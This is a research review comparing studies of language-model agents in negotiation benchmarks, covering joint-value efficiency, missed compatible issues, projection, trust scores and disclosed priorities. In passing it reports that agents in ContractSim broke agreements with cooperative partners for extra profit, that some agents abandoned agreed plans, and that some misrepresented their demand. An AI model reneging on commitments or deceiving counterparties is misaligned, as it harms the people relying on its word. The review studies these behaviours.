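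Part of the decline reflects a stricter standard. In a market, Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the highest joint value that any buyer–seller pair could create. Two agents that agree on the best contract available to them still fall short if another pairing would have created more value. The loss is real, but it comes from choosing the wrong partner rather than from bargaining badly. Since 120 of the 160 tasks are markets, the frontier rates of 21.2 and 14.5 percent mostly reflect market results and are weaker evidence about negotiation between two parties.

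### A supply contract with one term besides payment

Agents did far better with a simpler contract. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was strong or weak. The prompts gave both agents the payoff formulas, the possible demand distributions, the odds of each and the cost of delay, so the seller could work out what any contract would be worth to either type of buyer. The prompts contained no instructions on which contracts to offer or how to revise beliefs about the buyer.

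Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They classed each model as baseline, mid-tier or flagship. In some negotiations the same model played both sides. Others paired flagship models from different companies, or models of different tiers from one company.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the highest joint value available, called the first-best surplus. The payment cancels out of the joint value, as the price does in AgenticPay, so efficiency depends only on choosing the right quantity. Baseline models captured 91.0 percent of the surplus and flagship models 98.9 percent. Flagship models also took more rounds, 3.25 compared with 2.75, and Liang and Xu suggest they used the extra rounds to search for better contracts.

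Baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations. Mid-tier models did so in 0.6 percent, and flagship models never did. The efficiency figure cannot have counted these contracts as zero, because the baseline models scored 91.0 percent and would otherwise have scored at most 80.8 percent. An overpriced contract for the right quantity still has the maximum joint value, even if the buyer would have been better off with no deal. AgenticPay treats such a contract as a failure. Under that rule, the baseline models' score would drop to roughly 74 percent, assuming that the bad contracts had average joint value.

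Delay lowers efficiency even more. Liang and Xu compare the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a theoretical benchmark in which both sides plan ahead and update their beliefs correctly from each other's offers. Players in this equilibrium settle in 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took 2.98. When later agreements count for less, the delay removes 21 to 34 percent of first-best surplus, depending on how patient the parties are. If this loss adds to the value lost through wrong quantities, the agents achieve between 61 and 74 percent of first-best surplus.

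Losses of that size imply that each round after the first destroys roughly 11 to 19 percent of the deal's value. That rate would be plausible if a round took weeks, but software agents can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test and don't claim to estimate the real loss per round. At AgenticPay's rate of one percent a round, the same delay would reduce the deal's value by about two percent.

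The advantage of flagship models also depends on how much value is lost with each round of delay. They captured 98.9 percent of the possible joint value, compared with 91.0 percent for the other models, but needed half a round more. Judging from these averages, a loss of about 15 percent per round would cancel their advantage in joint value, but they would still be better at avoiding contracts that lose money.

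The companies' models differed more in how they divided value than in how much they created. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. The split doesn't affect the joint value, but in AgenticPay a perfectly efficient first-round deal with a 70/30 split would score only 87 out of 100.

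### Contracts for an uncertain future

A point table fixes a deal's value at signing, but many real contracts run for months, and their value depends on prices, accidents and whether both parties do what they promised. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study such contracts with ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices can change, food can spoil and deliveries can go missing. The agents write the contract themselves, without a fixed list of issues, and nobody tells them what a given contract is worth.

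Sajja and colleagues compute the frontier in three steps:

1. They translate the text of a contract into rules about which payments and deliveries would fulfil it. A contract qualifies only if the parties can fulfil it with a probability above a set threshold.
2. They calculate what the contract is worth to each party on average, assuming that both act in their own interest within its terms and stop cooperating only if the other side breaks it.
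3. They set a minimum value for one party and search for the contract that gives the other party the most. Repeating the search with different minimums traces the frontier.

The search assumes that both parties reveal everything they know, which self-interested negotiators have reason not to do. The frontier is therefore an upper bound. For a more modest comparison, Sajja and colleagues simulate negotiators that keep their information private and follow a fixed concession rule. Each starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. At time *t*, the target is

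outside option + (opening target − outside option) × (1 − (*t*/*t*_max)^(1/*β*)).

The last factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the deadline, so the negotiator ends up willing to accept a deal worth only as much as its outside option. A larger *β* makes the negotiator concede earlier. It accepts any offer that meets its current target and otherwise proposes a contract worth slightly more than the target.

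Language-model agents agreed on contracts that were efficient, achievable and good for both sides when the environment had little or no randomness, but they often failed on all three counts when it had a lot. In one highly random environment, only three of nine model pairings negotiated mutually beneficial contracts, and a heuristic baseline did better than the agents. The agents rarely added contingency clauses, which specify what happens if circumstances change, unless their instructions asked for them.

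An invented example shows why a missing clause can be so expensive. Suppose a customer values each meal at 10 dollars, and the supplier's cost per meal is equally likely to be 4 or 14 dollars. If the supplier promises 100 meals a week at 8 dollars each, whatever the cost, the customer gains 200 dollars a week and the supplier loses 100 on average. An agent that planned only for the low cost would miss this loss. If the contract instead requires delivery only in weeks when the cost is low, at 6 dollars a meal, the customer still gains an average of 200 dollars a week, and the supplier gains 100. The joint value triples, from 100 to 300 dollars a week.

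The frontier assumes that the parties keep their promises, so a contract's measured quality can overstate what the principals receive. The agents broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, even when the contracts were easy to fulfil, and earned extra profit by doing so. Direct instructions or penalties in the simulated institutions reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents' own gains also fell considerably.

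### Bargaining over price alone

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five frontier models bought from and sold to one another. The paper matches the description in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026), which publicised research on which of five leading models bargains best but didn't name the paper.

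The models negotiate only the price of a single item, so when a buyer and seller could both gain from a trade, they lose joint value only if they fail to agree. The deal rate among such pairs therefore measures efficiency, although it counts a missed gain of $1 the same as one of $100.

In the tournament, the model with the largest share of the gains also had the highest deal rate, although hard bargaining might be expected to reduce the number of deals. It opened with an aggressive price and then conceded enough to close. A cautious model that conceded quickly had both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. Bergemann and colleagues caution that these strategies are only associated with the results, and five models are too few to separate the effect of strategy from that of other differences between the models.

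When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation, the models showed a trade-off that was absent from the tournament. Their share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals and so created less joint value. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, restored the deal rate but reversed some of the increase in share.

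Even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller each know only their own limit, no voluntary trading procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. But agents also made deals that left the two sides worse off in total. For example, if the buyer would pay at most 80 dollars and the seller needs at least 100, a sale at any price reduces their joint value by 20 dollars.

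Among agents in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) that reached agreement at least 97 percent of the time, "surplus efficiency" ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to the range of joint-value shares in AgenticPay, but surplus efficiency appears to measure only the tested agent's own gain. The other side may have received the rest, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the deal was inefficient.

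### Are the agents different, or the yardsticks?

| | Liu and colleagues | Liang and Xu | Sajja and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues besides price | several | one (quantity) | open-ended, in prose | none |
| Transferable price | yes | yes | payments within the customer's budget | yes |
| Information about the other side | price limit and priorities hidden | payoff formulas known, buyer's demand hidden | preferences and supply risks private | price limit hidden |
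| Models | five | nine, in three tiers | language models in nine pairings | five |
| Measure | joint-value share, frontier rate, overall score | joint-value share | expected value compared with a computed frontier | deal rate |
| Tolerance | within 0.05 of the maximum | none needed for an average | small permitted chance that the contract cannot be fulfilled | any price that both sides can accept |
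| Main result | 57–67% of joint value; up to 21.2% of deals near the frontier | 95.4% of joint value before delay | efficient with low uncertainty, often not with high | highest deal rate for the toughest bargainer |

Differences between the models explain little of the gap between the first two columns. Even the baseline tier in the supply-chain study captured 91.0 percent of joint value, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a stronger model and the best in AgenticPay, averaged 67 percent across its agreements.

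AgenticPay's scoring formula is not the main reason either. A contract worth 95.4 percent of the maximum, split 70/30 and signed in the third round, would score about 80, nearly twice Gemini's 42.3. The rule for contracts that lose money matters for the baseline models, but flagship models in the supply-chain study never signed such a contract.

The remaining difference is in the tasks themselves. In the supply-chain study, agents choose one quantity and know the formulas that determine its value. In AgenticPay, they must settle several terms and learn the other side's priorities through conversation. The larger number of terms lowers the frontier rate most. An agent that gets each term right 90 percent of the time would get a five-term contract fully right 59 percent of the time. Li and colleagues' five-issue experiment had a frontier rate of 0.7 percent.

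The shape of the payoffs probably matters too. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, each unit sells for 10 dollars and costs 4 to make, and unsold units are worthless. An order of *q* units then creates an expected joint value of 6*q* − *q*²/20, which peaks at 180 dollars for 60 units. An order of 50 units still creates 175 dollars, or 97 percent of the maximum, and any order from 47 to 73 would pass a tolerance of 0.05. Stocking decisions under uncertain demand generally have a flat peak like this, so moderate mistakes lose little value. AgenticPay's payoffs have no flat peak. In the rental example, every month short of the longest lease costs the same 6 dollars.

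Liu and colleagues tested how far their results depend on such choices by rescoring the same signed contracts with different payoffs. When they made the terms other than price half as important, the average Nash product rose for all five models (from 0.075 to 0.079 for Gemini). When they made those terms 50 percent more important, it fell for all five (to 0.066 for Gemini). An experimenter's choice of payoffs can therefore make agents look somewhat better or worse even when the agreements are the same. But the shifts were small, and the scores stayed far below the maximum of 0.25 in every version.

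Agents perform differently when measured the same way. On identical tasks, Gemini scored 42.3 and InternVL3-38B scored 22.9, and flagship models beat baseline models by eight percentage points on supply contracts. Changing the task can matter just as much. In ContractSim, increasing the randomness alone turned efficient contracts into ones that often left a party worse off than if it had not signed.

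## Where do the agents lose joint value?

Agents can lose joint value by settling for a worse option on a compatible issue, failing to trade concessions between issues, or ending without a deal when one was possible. In the X/Y/Z example, where the best package is worth 160 points, the losses are as follows.

| What goes wrong | Package (X, Y, Z) | Points A/B | Joint value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
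| Compatible issue missed by one step | first, third, middle | 70/70 | 20 points (12.5%) |
| Trade between X and Y not made | middle, middle, first | 60/60 | 40 points (25%) |
| Both | middle, middle, middle | 50/50 | 60 points (37.5%) |
| No deal | none | 15/15 | 130 points (81%) |

One failed negotiation here loses as much joint value as missing the compatible issue six or seven times. But failed negotiations are rare in some experiments and common in others, so the main source of loss varies with the rules.

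### Missing what both sides want

A September 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on poor terms. Each of its 40 artificial scenarios is a job offer or a supply contract with five issues. One issue is compatible, one is distributive and matters equally to both sides, and one matters little to either. The sides weight the other two differently, which leaves room for logrolling. Agents from two model families, which the preprint's text does not name, negotiated each scenario four times. The families swapped roles, and the agents were either told to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed to misrepresent them.

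The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations (96.2 percent), after about six turns on average. The table compares these deals with a random package that both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Compared scenario by scenario, the agents lost 3.7 percentage points less joint value than the random package (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 5.1). The other two differences, in the frontier rate and on the compatible issue, could be due to chance. The frontier rate is not very informative because it amounts to a single deal, and random choice would have produced fewer than two. The result for the compatible issue is more surprising because the agents could talk and still did no better than random choice.

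A deal closes when one agent accepts the other's package, so in every deal that missed the compatible issue, the agent that wrote the accepted package had offered an option that was worse for both agents. In the X/Y/Z example, this is like A offering the middle option on Z as a concession, which loses each of them 10 points. The failure looks even odder because the agent could have avoided it without knowing anything about its partner, by asking for its own favourite option on that issue.

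People make a similar mistake. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many never noticed when their interests were fully compatible, and they settled for worse agreements. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on this kind of failure and noted that people sometimes choose the worse outcome even when they realise that they want the same thing.

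The agents seem to miss compatible issues more often than people do. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation in which Thompson had pairs of people negotiate eight issues, two of them compatible. Thirty-nine percent of pairs missed the mutually preferred option on at least one compatible issue. The average miss rate per compatible issue was therefore between 19.5 percent, if no pair missed both, and 39 percent, if every pair that missed one also missed the other. The agents' rate of 76.6 percent is about twice the upper figure, although the two tasks differ and Li and colleagues did not test people on their task.

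The result that Li and colleagues call the signature of the human bias doesn't show that the agents assumed a conflict. Agents that ignored the compatible issue would also miss the option both sides prefer about as often as random choice does. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask agents during the negotiation which option they thought the other side wanted.

A milder version of the failure appears with other models. In the game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents share a pool of resources, such as wood and stone, and use them to complete private projects worth points. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders separately. In a third of the games, both sides could earn their maximum points at once. Agents still missed the best joint result in about 30 percent of these games. Pairs of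 GPT-5 mini agents missed it in 13 percent and pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents in 56 percent. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model had solved alone when it could see both sides' projects, so the difficulty was not the calculation.

### Missed trades and projection

Even when Li and colleagues' agents chose the best option on the compatible issue, they almost always missed an improvement elsewhere. Every deal on the frontier must include that option, since switching to it would help both sides. The agents chose it in 36 deals, but only one of these was on the frontier. They could have improved the other 35 by changing their choices on the remaining four issues, though in some cases the gain may have been tiny.

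Li and colleagues also gave the finished transcripts to a model and asked it to infer the partner's priorities, which an agent needs to know to make a good trade. When the model read a transcript as one of the negotiators, it correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random guess among the five issues.

They then tested for projection, the tendency to assume that others care about the same things as oneself. The model read the transcript as an outsider with its own point table, and the experimenters changed only that table. One version gave the outsider the same weights as the partner, and another gave it inverted weights.

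| Role and point table | Partner's top priority named correctly | Compatible issue recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| Outsider, baseline table | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| Outsider, same weights as the partner | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Outsider, inverted weights | 51.6% | 35.3% |

Accuracy differed by 15.0 percentage points between the two versions (95 percent interval 10.9 to 19.1). The outsider's table contains no information about the partner, so a reader that relied only on the transcript would have answered the same way with either version. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

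Projection can make an agent miss a trade that would benefit both sides. If A in the X/Y/Z example cares most about X and assumes that B does too, A has no reason to expect B to give up X in return for Y, and the middle option on both looks like the best available compromise. Projection was especially misleading in Li and colleagues' scenarios because the two sides always had different top priorities, so a negotiator that attributed its own top priority to its partner was always wrong.

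But this kind of projection does not explain why the agents missed the compatible issue, because the model recognised that issue about as often with matching weights as with inverted ones. An agent that assumed its partner wanted the same option, and not just that the issue mattered equally to both, would have been right about the compatible issue. Thompson and Hastie likewise found that the two errors were separate in people, since those who wrongly treated the negotiation as a contest over a fixed total were not especially likely to overlook compatible interests.

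It is also uncertain how much harm projection does. Inverted weights lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points from the outsider's baseline, so most of the 15-point difference comes from better answers when the tables matched. Li and colleagues always gave the model its own table when it read a transcript, so they cannot say how accurate a reader with no stake would be.

A single model answered all 2,880 questions about the transcripts, including those posed to it as a negotiator, so its answers may differ from what the negotiating agents inferred at the time. The model did about equally well as a negotiator and as an outsider, whereas Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, found that neutral human observers noticed compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. This contrast may mean little, since the same model read the same text in both roles. The model also predicted what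 the partner believed about its priorities 72.5 percent of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they understand each other, but some predictions may have matched because the same model gave both answers.

The model also greatly overestimated how much the partner needed. Its guesses of the partner's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on average and almost always too high, so it guessed about 53 out of 100 when 30 would have been enough. If the negotiating agents made the same error, it could help explain why they conceded on issues where nobody had asked them to.

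Deception explains little of the lost value. Deals lost 19.5 percent of joint value when the agents were told to be truthful and 21.6 percent when they were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents may not have misled each other much even when allowed to, since they had no instruction to do so. But deception doesn't explain why agents told to be truthful still lost almost a fifth of the joint value.

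Deals were also not much better when the model had inferred its partner's preferences more accurately. Li and colleagues split the negotiations by this accuracy and found that the more accurate group lost 20.0 percent of joint value, compared with 21.3 percent for the less accurate group. The more accurate group captured the compatible issue more often, in 26.7 percent of deals compared with 18.8 percent, but with 154 deals a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The comparison also can't show whether better understanding improves deals, because the experimenters measured accuracy after the negotiation and did not vary it beforehand.

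Agents sometimes divided a shared resource equally, but this doesn't seem to have made them more likely to miss the best joint result. Yao and colleagues found that both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5 percent of rounds, which they interpret as a shortcut that saves agents from finding out what each side needs. Of these rounds, 48.8 percent fell short of the best joint result, compared with about 48 percent of all rounds.

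More often, pairs stopped looking for improvements. When a pair faced a scenario again after reaching a workable but suboptimal allocation, it repeated that allocation 29.2 percent of the time. In games with fully compatible goals, the figure was 46.0 percent. Those pairs were already doing fairly well, so they may have had less reason to reopen the discussion.

### Deals that fail although one was possible

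Failed negotiations contributed little to the loss in experiments where agents almost always agreed. If the six failures in Li and colleagues' experiment count as zero value, the total loss rises from 20.5 to about 23.5 percent of joint value, and the failures account for less than four percentage points of it. Liang and Xu calculated that agents negotiating supply contracts lost 4.56 percent of the possible joint value, excluding the cost of delay. Poor terms in otherwise acceptable contracts accounted for 2.89 points, failed negotiations for 1.11, and contracts that lost money for one side for 0.56.

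The terms of those contracts are poor because they set the wrong quantity. This probably happened in part because sellers did not know how strong demand was. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average demand of 60, while buyers that moved first asked for 77.8 units when demand was strong and 41.6 when it was weak. Buyers with strong demand tended to end up with 7.1 percent less than the efficient quantity. Some of them pretended that demand was weak to get a better price, although Liang and Xu caution that the low quantities alone do not prove that pretending caused the shortfall.

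In Yao and colleagues' game, failures caused far greater losses. Agents can agree on a plan, but the plan isn't binding. If their combined orders exceed the supply, both get nothing, which happened in 15.7 percent of rounds. Because such a round loses its entire value, the rate of excess orders can be compared directly with the total loss. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with strongly conflicting goals played each other, they lost 36.3 percent of the possible joint reward, and excess orders accounted for 30.0 percentage points of that. Across all pairs of models and levels of conflict, excess orders caused between about half and nine tenths of the loss.

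In 41.7 percent of the rounds with excess orders, an agent had abandoned an agreed plan, according to a model's annotations of the transcripts. In some of these rounds, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the first agent then worked out its order from scratch without mentioning the proposal. Agents cannot abandon an agreement this way in Li and colleagues' experiment, where acceptance fixes the terms.

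*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* examines another way to lose a possible deal, in which one of five negotiating parties, the saboteur, secretly wants no agreement. The parties take turns proposing packages for up to 15 rounds, and a package passes if at least four parties accept it. The same parties play 20 different games in a row. Every game has between seven and ten packages that all four honest parties could accept, and their four votes are enough to pass one. But when the saboteur votes against a package, any one honest party can defeat it by rejecting it too.

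After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried the scores into the next. By the fifth game in the main version of the experiment, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. When the agents had scores but no advice on how to use them, 47.0 to 64.5 percent of games ended without an agreement, depending on the model, the scoring method and the version of the game.

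Most of the failed games came close to a deal. In the main version, two honest agents had instructions to bargain hard. In around 90 percent of failed games between Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with trust scores, and in up to 48 percent of those between Grok 4.1 Fast agents, one of these two joined the saboteur in rejecting a package that every honest party could have accepted. One agent turned down 77 points to try for 92 because it judged that there was still time. The agents that blocked these packages had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised only 0.8 percent of the time that the saboteur's rejection made their own vote decisive.

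The loss came almost entirely from the number of failures, since the deals that passed were similarly good in every condition. In the main version, an agreement gave each honest party an average of 18 to 19 points above its reservation value, with or without trust scores.

Advice on how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting helped Grok much more than Gemini. With one hard bargainer among the honest parties, Grok's agreement rate reached as much as 68.5 percent with the advice, compared with 45.5 percent without any scores. Gemini's scores were more accurate, but its agreement rate did not change significantly in the main version and rose by at most 16 points in the other. Its hard bargainers usually ignored the scores or set them aside when they cast a deciding vote.

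The advice worked only when the scores reflected past behaviour. When the advice stayed the same but every score was 0.5, both models agreed less often in all 12 comparisons. With random scores, they agreed less often in 11 of the 12.

The experimenters define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores, under any instructions for using them. They cannot try every instruction, but any instruction that raises the rate shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase. Because advice might also improve the scores themselves, they replayed the games with the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and added only the advice. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed their scores, so better use of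 the same scores could have prevented at least 30 to 47 percent of the failures in that version. In the main version, the rate rose by only 3.5 to 8.0 points, which could be chance.

The experimenters focused on two models that often failed to agree, so these failure rates do not apply to language-model agents in general. Without trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash closed 94.5 percent of games in the main version, almost always on terms that met the honest parties' reservation values. GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning switched off closed 99.5 percent, but in about two thirds of its games an agent accepted less than its reservation value. The instructions also contributed to the deadlocks. The experimenters told the hard bargainers to hold out for more than their reservation value until the others seemed unlikely to offer more, so an agent that rejected an acceptable package in round 8 of 15 may have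 been following its prompt.

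## Does knowing what the other side wants lead to better deals?

Li and colleagues suggest testing whether better understanding leads to better deals by varying how much each agent knows about the other side's preferences before the negotiation starts. If hidden preferences were the only cause of inefficient deals, agents that knew them should reach the frontier.

The agents might still miss the better deal. Suppose that A and B in the X/Y/Z example settle for the middle option on every issue, worth 50/50. A may have failed to work out that B cares most about Y, known this but not thought of giving up Y in return for X, or proposed that trade and been turned down. All three failures lead to the same contract, so scoring the contract cannot show which one occurred.

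### Telling agents the other side's priorities

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using a simulated car sale. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The experimenters draw new random weights for both sides in each trial. The buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, but they may or may not want the same colour or warranty.

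An agent's utility *U* is a weighted sum over the terms. Cosentino and colleagues report each agent's gain as

(*U* − *U*_worst) / (*U*_best − *U*_worst),

where *U*_worst and *U*_best are its utilities for the worst and best contracts within its permitted ranges. The worst contract also sets the reservation value, so 0 means no better than walking away and 1 means that the agent got everything it wanted. Almost any contract within both sides' ranges is therefore better than no deal.

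The preference lists in the prompts sort the terms into critical, important and flexible and give a direction for each, such as a lower price, but they contain no numerical weights, even for the agent's own side. An informed agent also gets a similar list for the other side, with advice on exploiting it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side needs most. The experimenters gave this extra list to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B on both sides. They then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both are openly available reasoning models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

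The table shows the average gains in completed deals and the share of negotiations that failed.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Qwen3: buyer / seller | Joint gain | No deal | DeepSeek-R1: buyer / seller | Joint gain | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 / 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.640 / 0.411 | 1.051 | 11% |
| buyer only | 0.666 / 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.627 / 0.448 | 1.075 | 5% |
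| seller only | 0.719 / 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.710 / 0.395 | 1.105 | 10% |
| both | 0.729 / 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.681 / 0.440 | 1.120 | 8% |

Informing both sides raised the joint gain in completed deals by 5 percent with Qwen3 and 7 percent with DeepSeek-R1. In a second experiment that included the "neither" and "both" conditions, it also reduced the average distance from a deal to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3 and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. Each drop is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reducing the distance by about a third is a real improvement in efficiency, although Cosentino and colleagues stress how little the information helped the agents that had it.

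Part of the other two thirds may remain because the lists are coarse. An agent that knows price is critical to both sides can't tell which side cares more, so it can't always tell which trades would help both. Disclosing the exact weights would show how much of the remaining distance comes from missing information.

Failed negotiations make the benefit less certain. If failed negotiations count as zero gain, telling both sides what the other wants raised the average joint gain with Qwen3 by 4 percent in the first experiment but lowered it by 3 percent in the second, where the failure rate rose from 5 to 13 percent. With DeepSeek-R1, the average joint gain rose by 10 percent in the first experiment and 2 percent in the second.

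The informed side did not reliably benefit. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's gain rose by 0.069 with Qwen3 and 0.070 with DeepSeek-R1, each about three times the standard error. The seller's own gain fell by 0.044 and 0.016, respectively, though both declines could be chance. When only the buyer had the list, there was no clear effect on its own gain, which rose by 0.016 with one model and fell by 0.013 with the other.

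The informed seller lost less than the buyer gained, so the joint value of completed deals rose slightly. For example, a seller that learns how badly the buyer wants a luxury interior and then gives it away may improve the deal for the pair while serving its own principal poorly.

### Concessions without a return

Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the agents had taken in the information by using a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the five terms that mattered most to the other side and got the direction of the other side's preference right. Informed buyers passed 70 percent accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. In one trial, the buyer noted before any offer was made that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service,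 and cared little about the trade-in value or down payment.

This accuracy shows that the agents noticed and remembered the list of preferences in their prompts, which is easier than inferring them from a conversation. Agents without the list did better than chance but clearly worse than agents with it. The experiment therefore separates knowing preferences from using them, but it doesn't show that agents are good at inferring them.

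Cosentino and colleagues then examined how each agent changed its offer from one turn to the next. For each turn they calculated a concession *c* and an own gain *g*:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*_f Δ_f) and *g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θ*_k) Δ_k.

The sum for *c* covers the terms *f* that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, and *d*_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believed the other side wanted. The sum for *g* covers the agent's own *K* most important terms, and the sign of each term's weight *θ*_k shows which direction the agent wanted. Both *c* and *g* can be positive for the same offer, as when a seller concedes a luxury interior but gains a higher price.

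When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had information, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen3 sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both buyers and sellers moved towards what they thought the other side wanted.

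The measure probably understates how much the agents traded. If a seller improves the warranty and the buyer responds with a higher price, *g* does not count the seller's compensation because it comes on the buyer's turn. A concession on a term that matters greatly to both sides also lowers *g* automatically.

The final contracts are better evidence that sellers gave things away. With Qwen3, when the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers did not make up for these concessions through the price. When the seller gave way on the model or interior, the average final price was within 1,000 dollars of the average when the buyer gave way.

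In 123 sedan negotiations pooled from the four conditions, the final price instead closely followed the first price either agent mentioned and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

This fixation on the first price can reduce the deal's joint value, because a dollar is worth more points to one side than to the other in this task. Suppose that moving from the lowest price to the highest gains the seller 40 points and loses the buyer 15. Their combined score is then greatest at the highest price, and the seller can compensate the buyer with better terms on other issues. If the weights are reversed, the lowest price is best for their combined score. Agents that stay close to an opening price in the middle will miss the trade in both cases.

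The weak link to the weights is less surprising because the prompts told agents only whether price was critical, important or flexible. Cosentino and colleagues did not vary the opening price themselves, so an agent's general toughness could explain both a high opening price and a high final price. Assigning the opening price at random would show how much of the relationship is due to anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number mentioned.

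### A simulated counterpart with a known limit

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark designed to locate failures more precisely. The tested agent bargains over a single price with a simulated counterpart that follows fixed rules. The counterpart has a hidden type, which consists of its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A language model words the counterpart's messages but cannot change its prices or decisions.

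After its opening offer, the counterpart moves part of the way towards its limit *r* each time:

new price = old price − *λ* × (old price − *r*) + random noise.

The concession rate *λ* depends on the counterpart's urgency and stance and on how much the tested agent has conceded recently. A neutral counterpart with average urgency, facing an agent that has not conceded, has a *λ* of 0.26. If this counterpart is selling with a limit of 60 dollars and opens at 100, its next two offers without noise are 89.60 and 81.90. Its first concession is 10.40 dollars and each later one is 74 percent of the one before, so the concessions add up to 10.40/0.26 = 40 dollars. A buyer that assumed a constant rate could work out the limit from these three offers. Noise and the counterpart's reactions make this harder in the benchmark, but the offers still carry information about the limit.

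Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides. In the rest, they measured the tested agent's gain as a share of the gap between the two sides' price limits, counting failed negotiations as zero. This share, called "surplus efficiency", ranged from 0.522 to 0.694 among agents that closed nearly every possible deal.

The range describes one agent's surplus, not joint efficiency. Joint efficiency falls here only when the agents miss a possible deal. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, at the bottom of the range, closed 99.9 percent of these deals and so lost almost none, although its counterparts received nearly half of the joint value. GPT-4o mini closed only 52.2 percent and earned 0.189. A simple program that conceded 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer earned 0.387.

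The benchmark compares versions of the counterpart that set prices by the same rules but word their messages differently. In one version, the messages hint at the counterpart's stance, and in the other they are always neutral. All 13 models earned less when the wording was informative, by between 0.009 for GPT-5.4 and 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For nine of them, the 95 percent interval excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain badly. But the informative messages differed in tone as well as content, so the result doesn't show that information itself was harmful. An experiment could separate the two by stating the counterpart's stance in neutral language.

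The agents also reported their estimates of the counterpart's type in every round. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, even though each new offer gave the agent more evidence. Models with more accurate estimates did not reliably earn more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest error of all 13 models but earned 0.639, while Grok 4.20 had the smallest error and earned 0.601.

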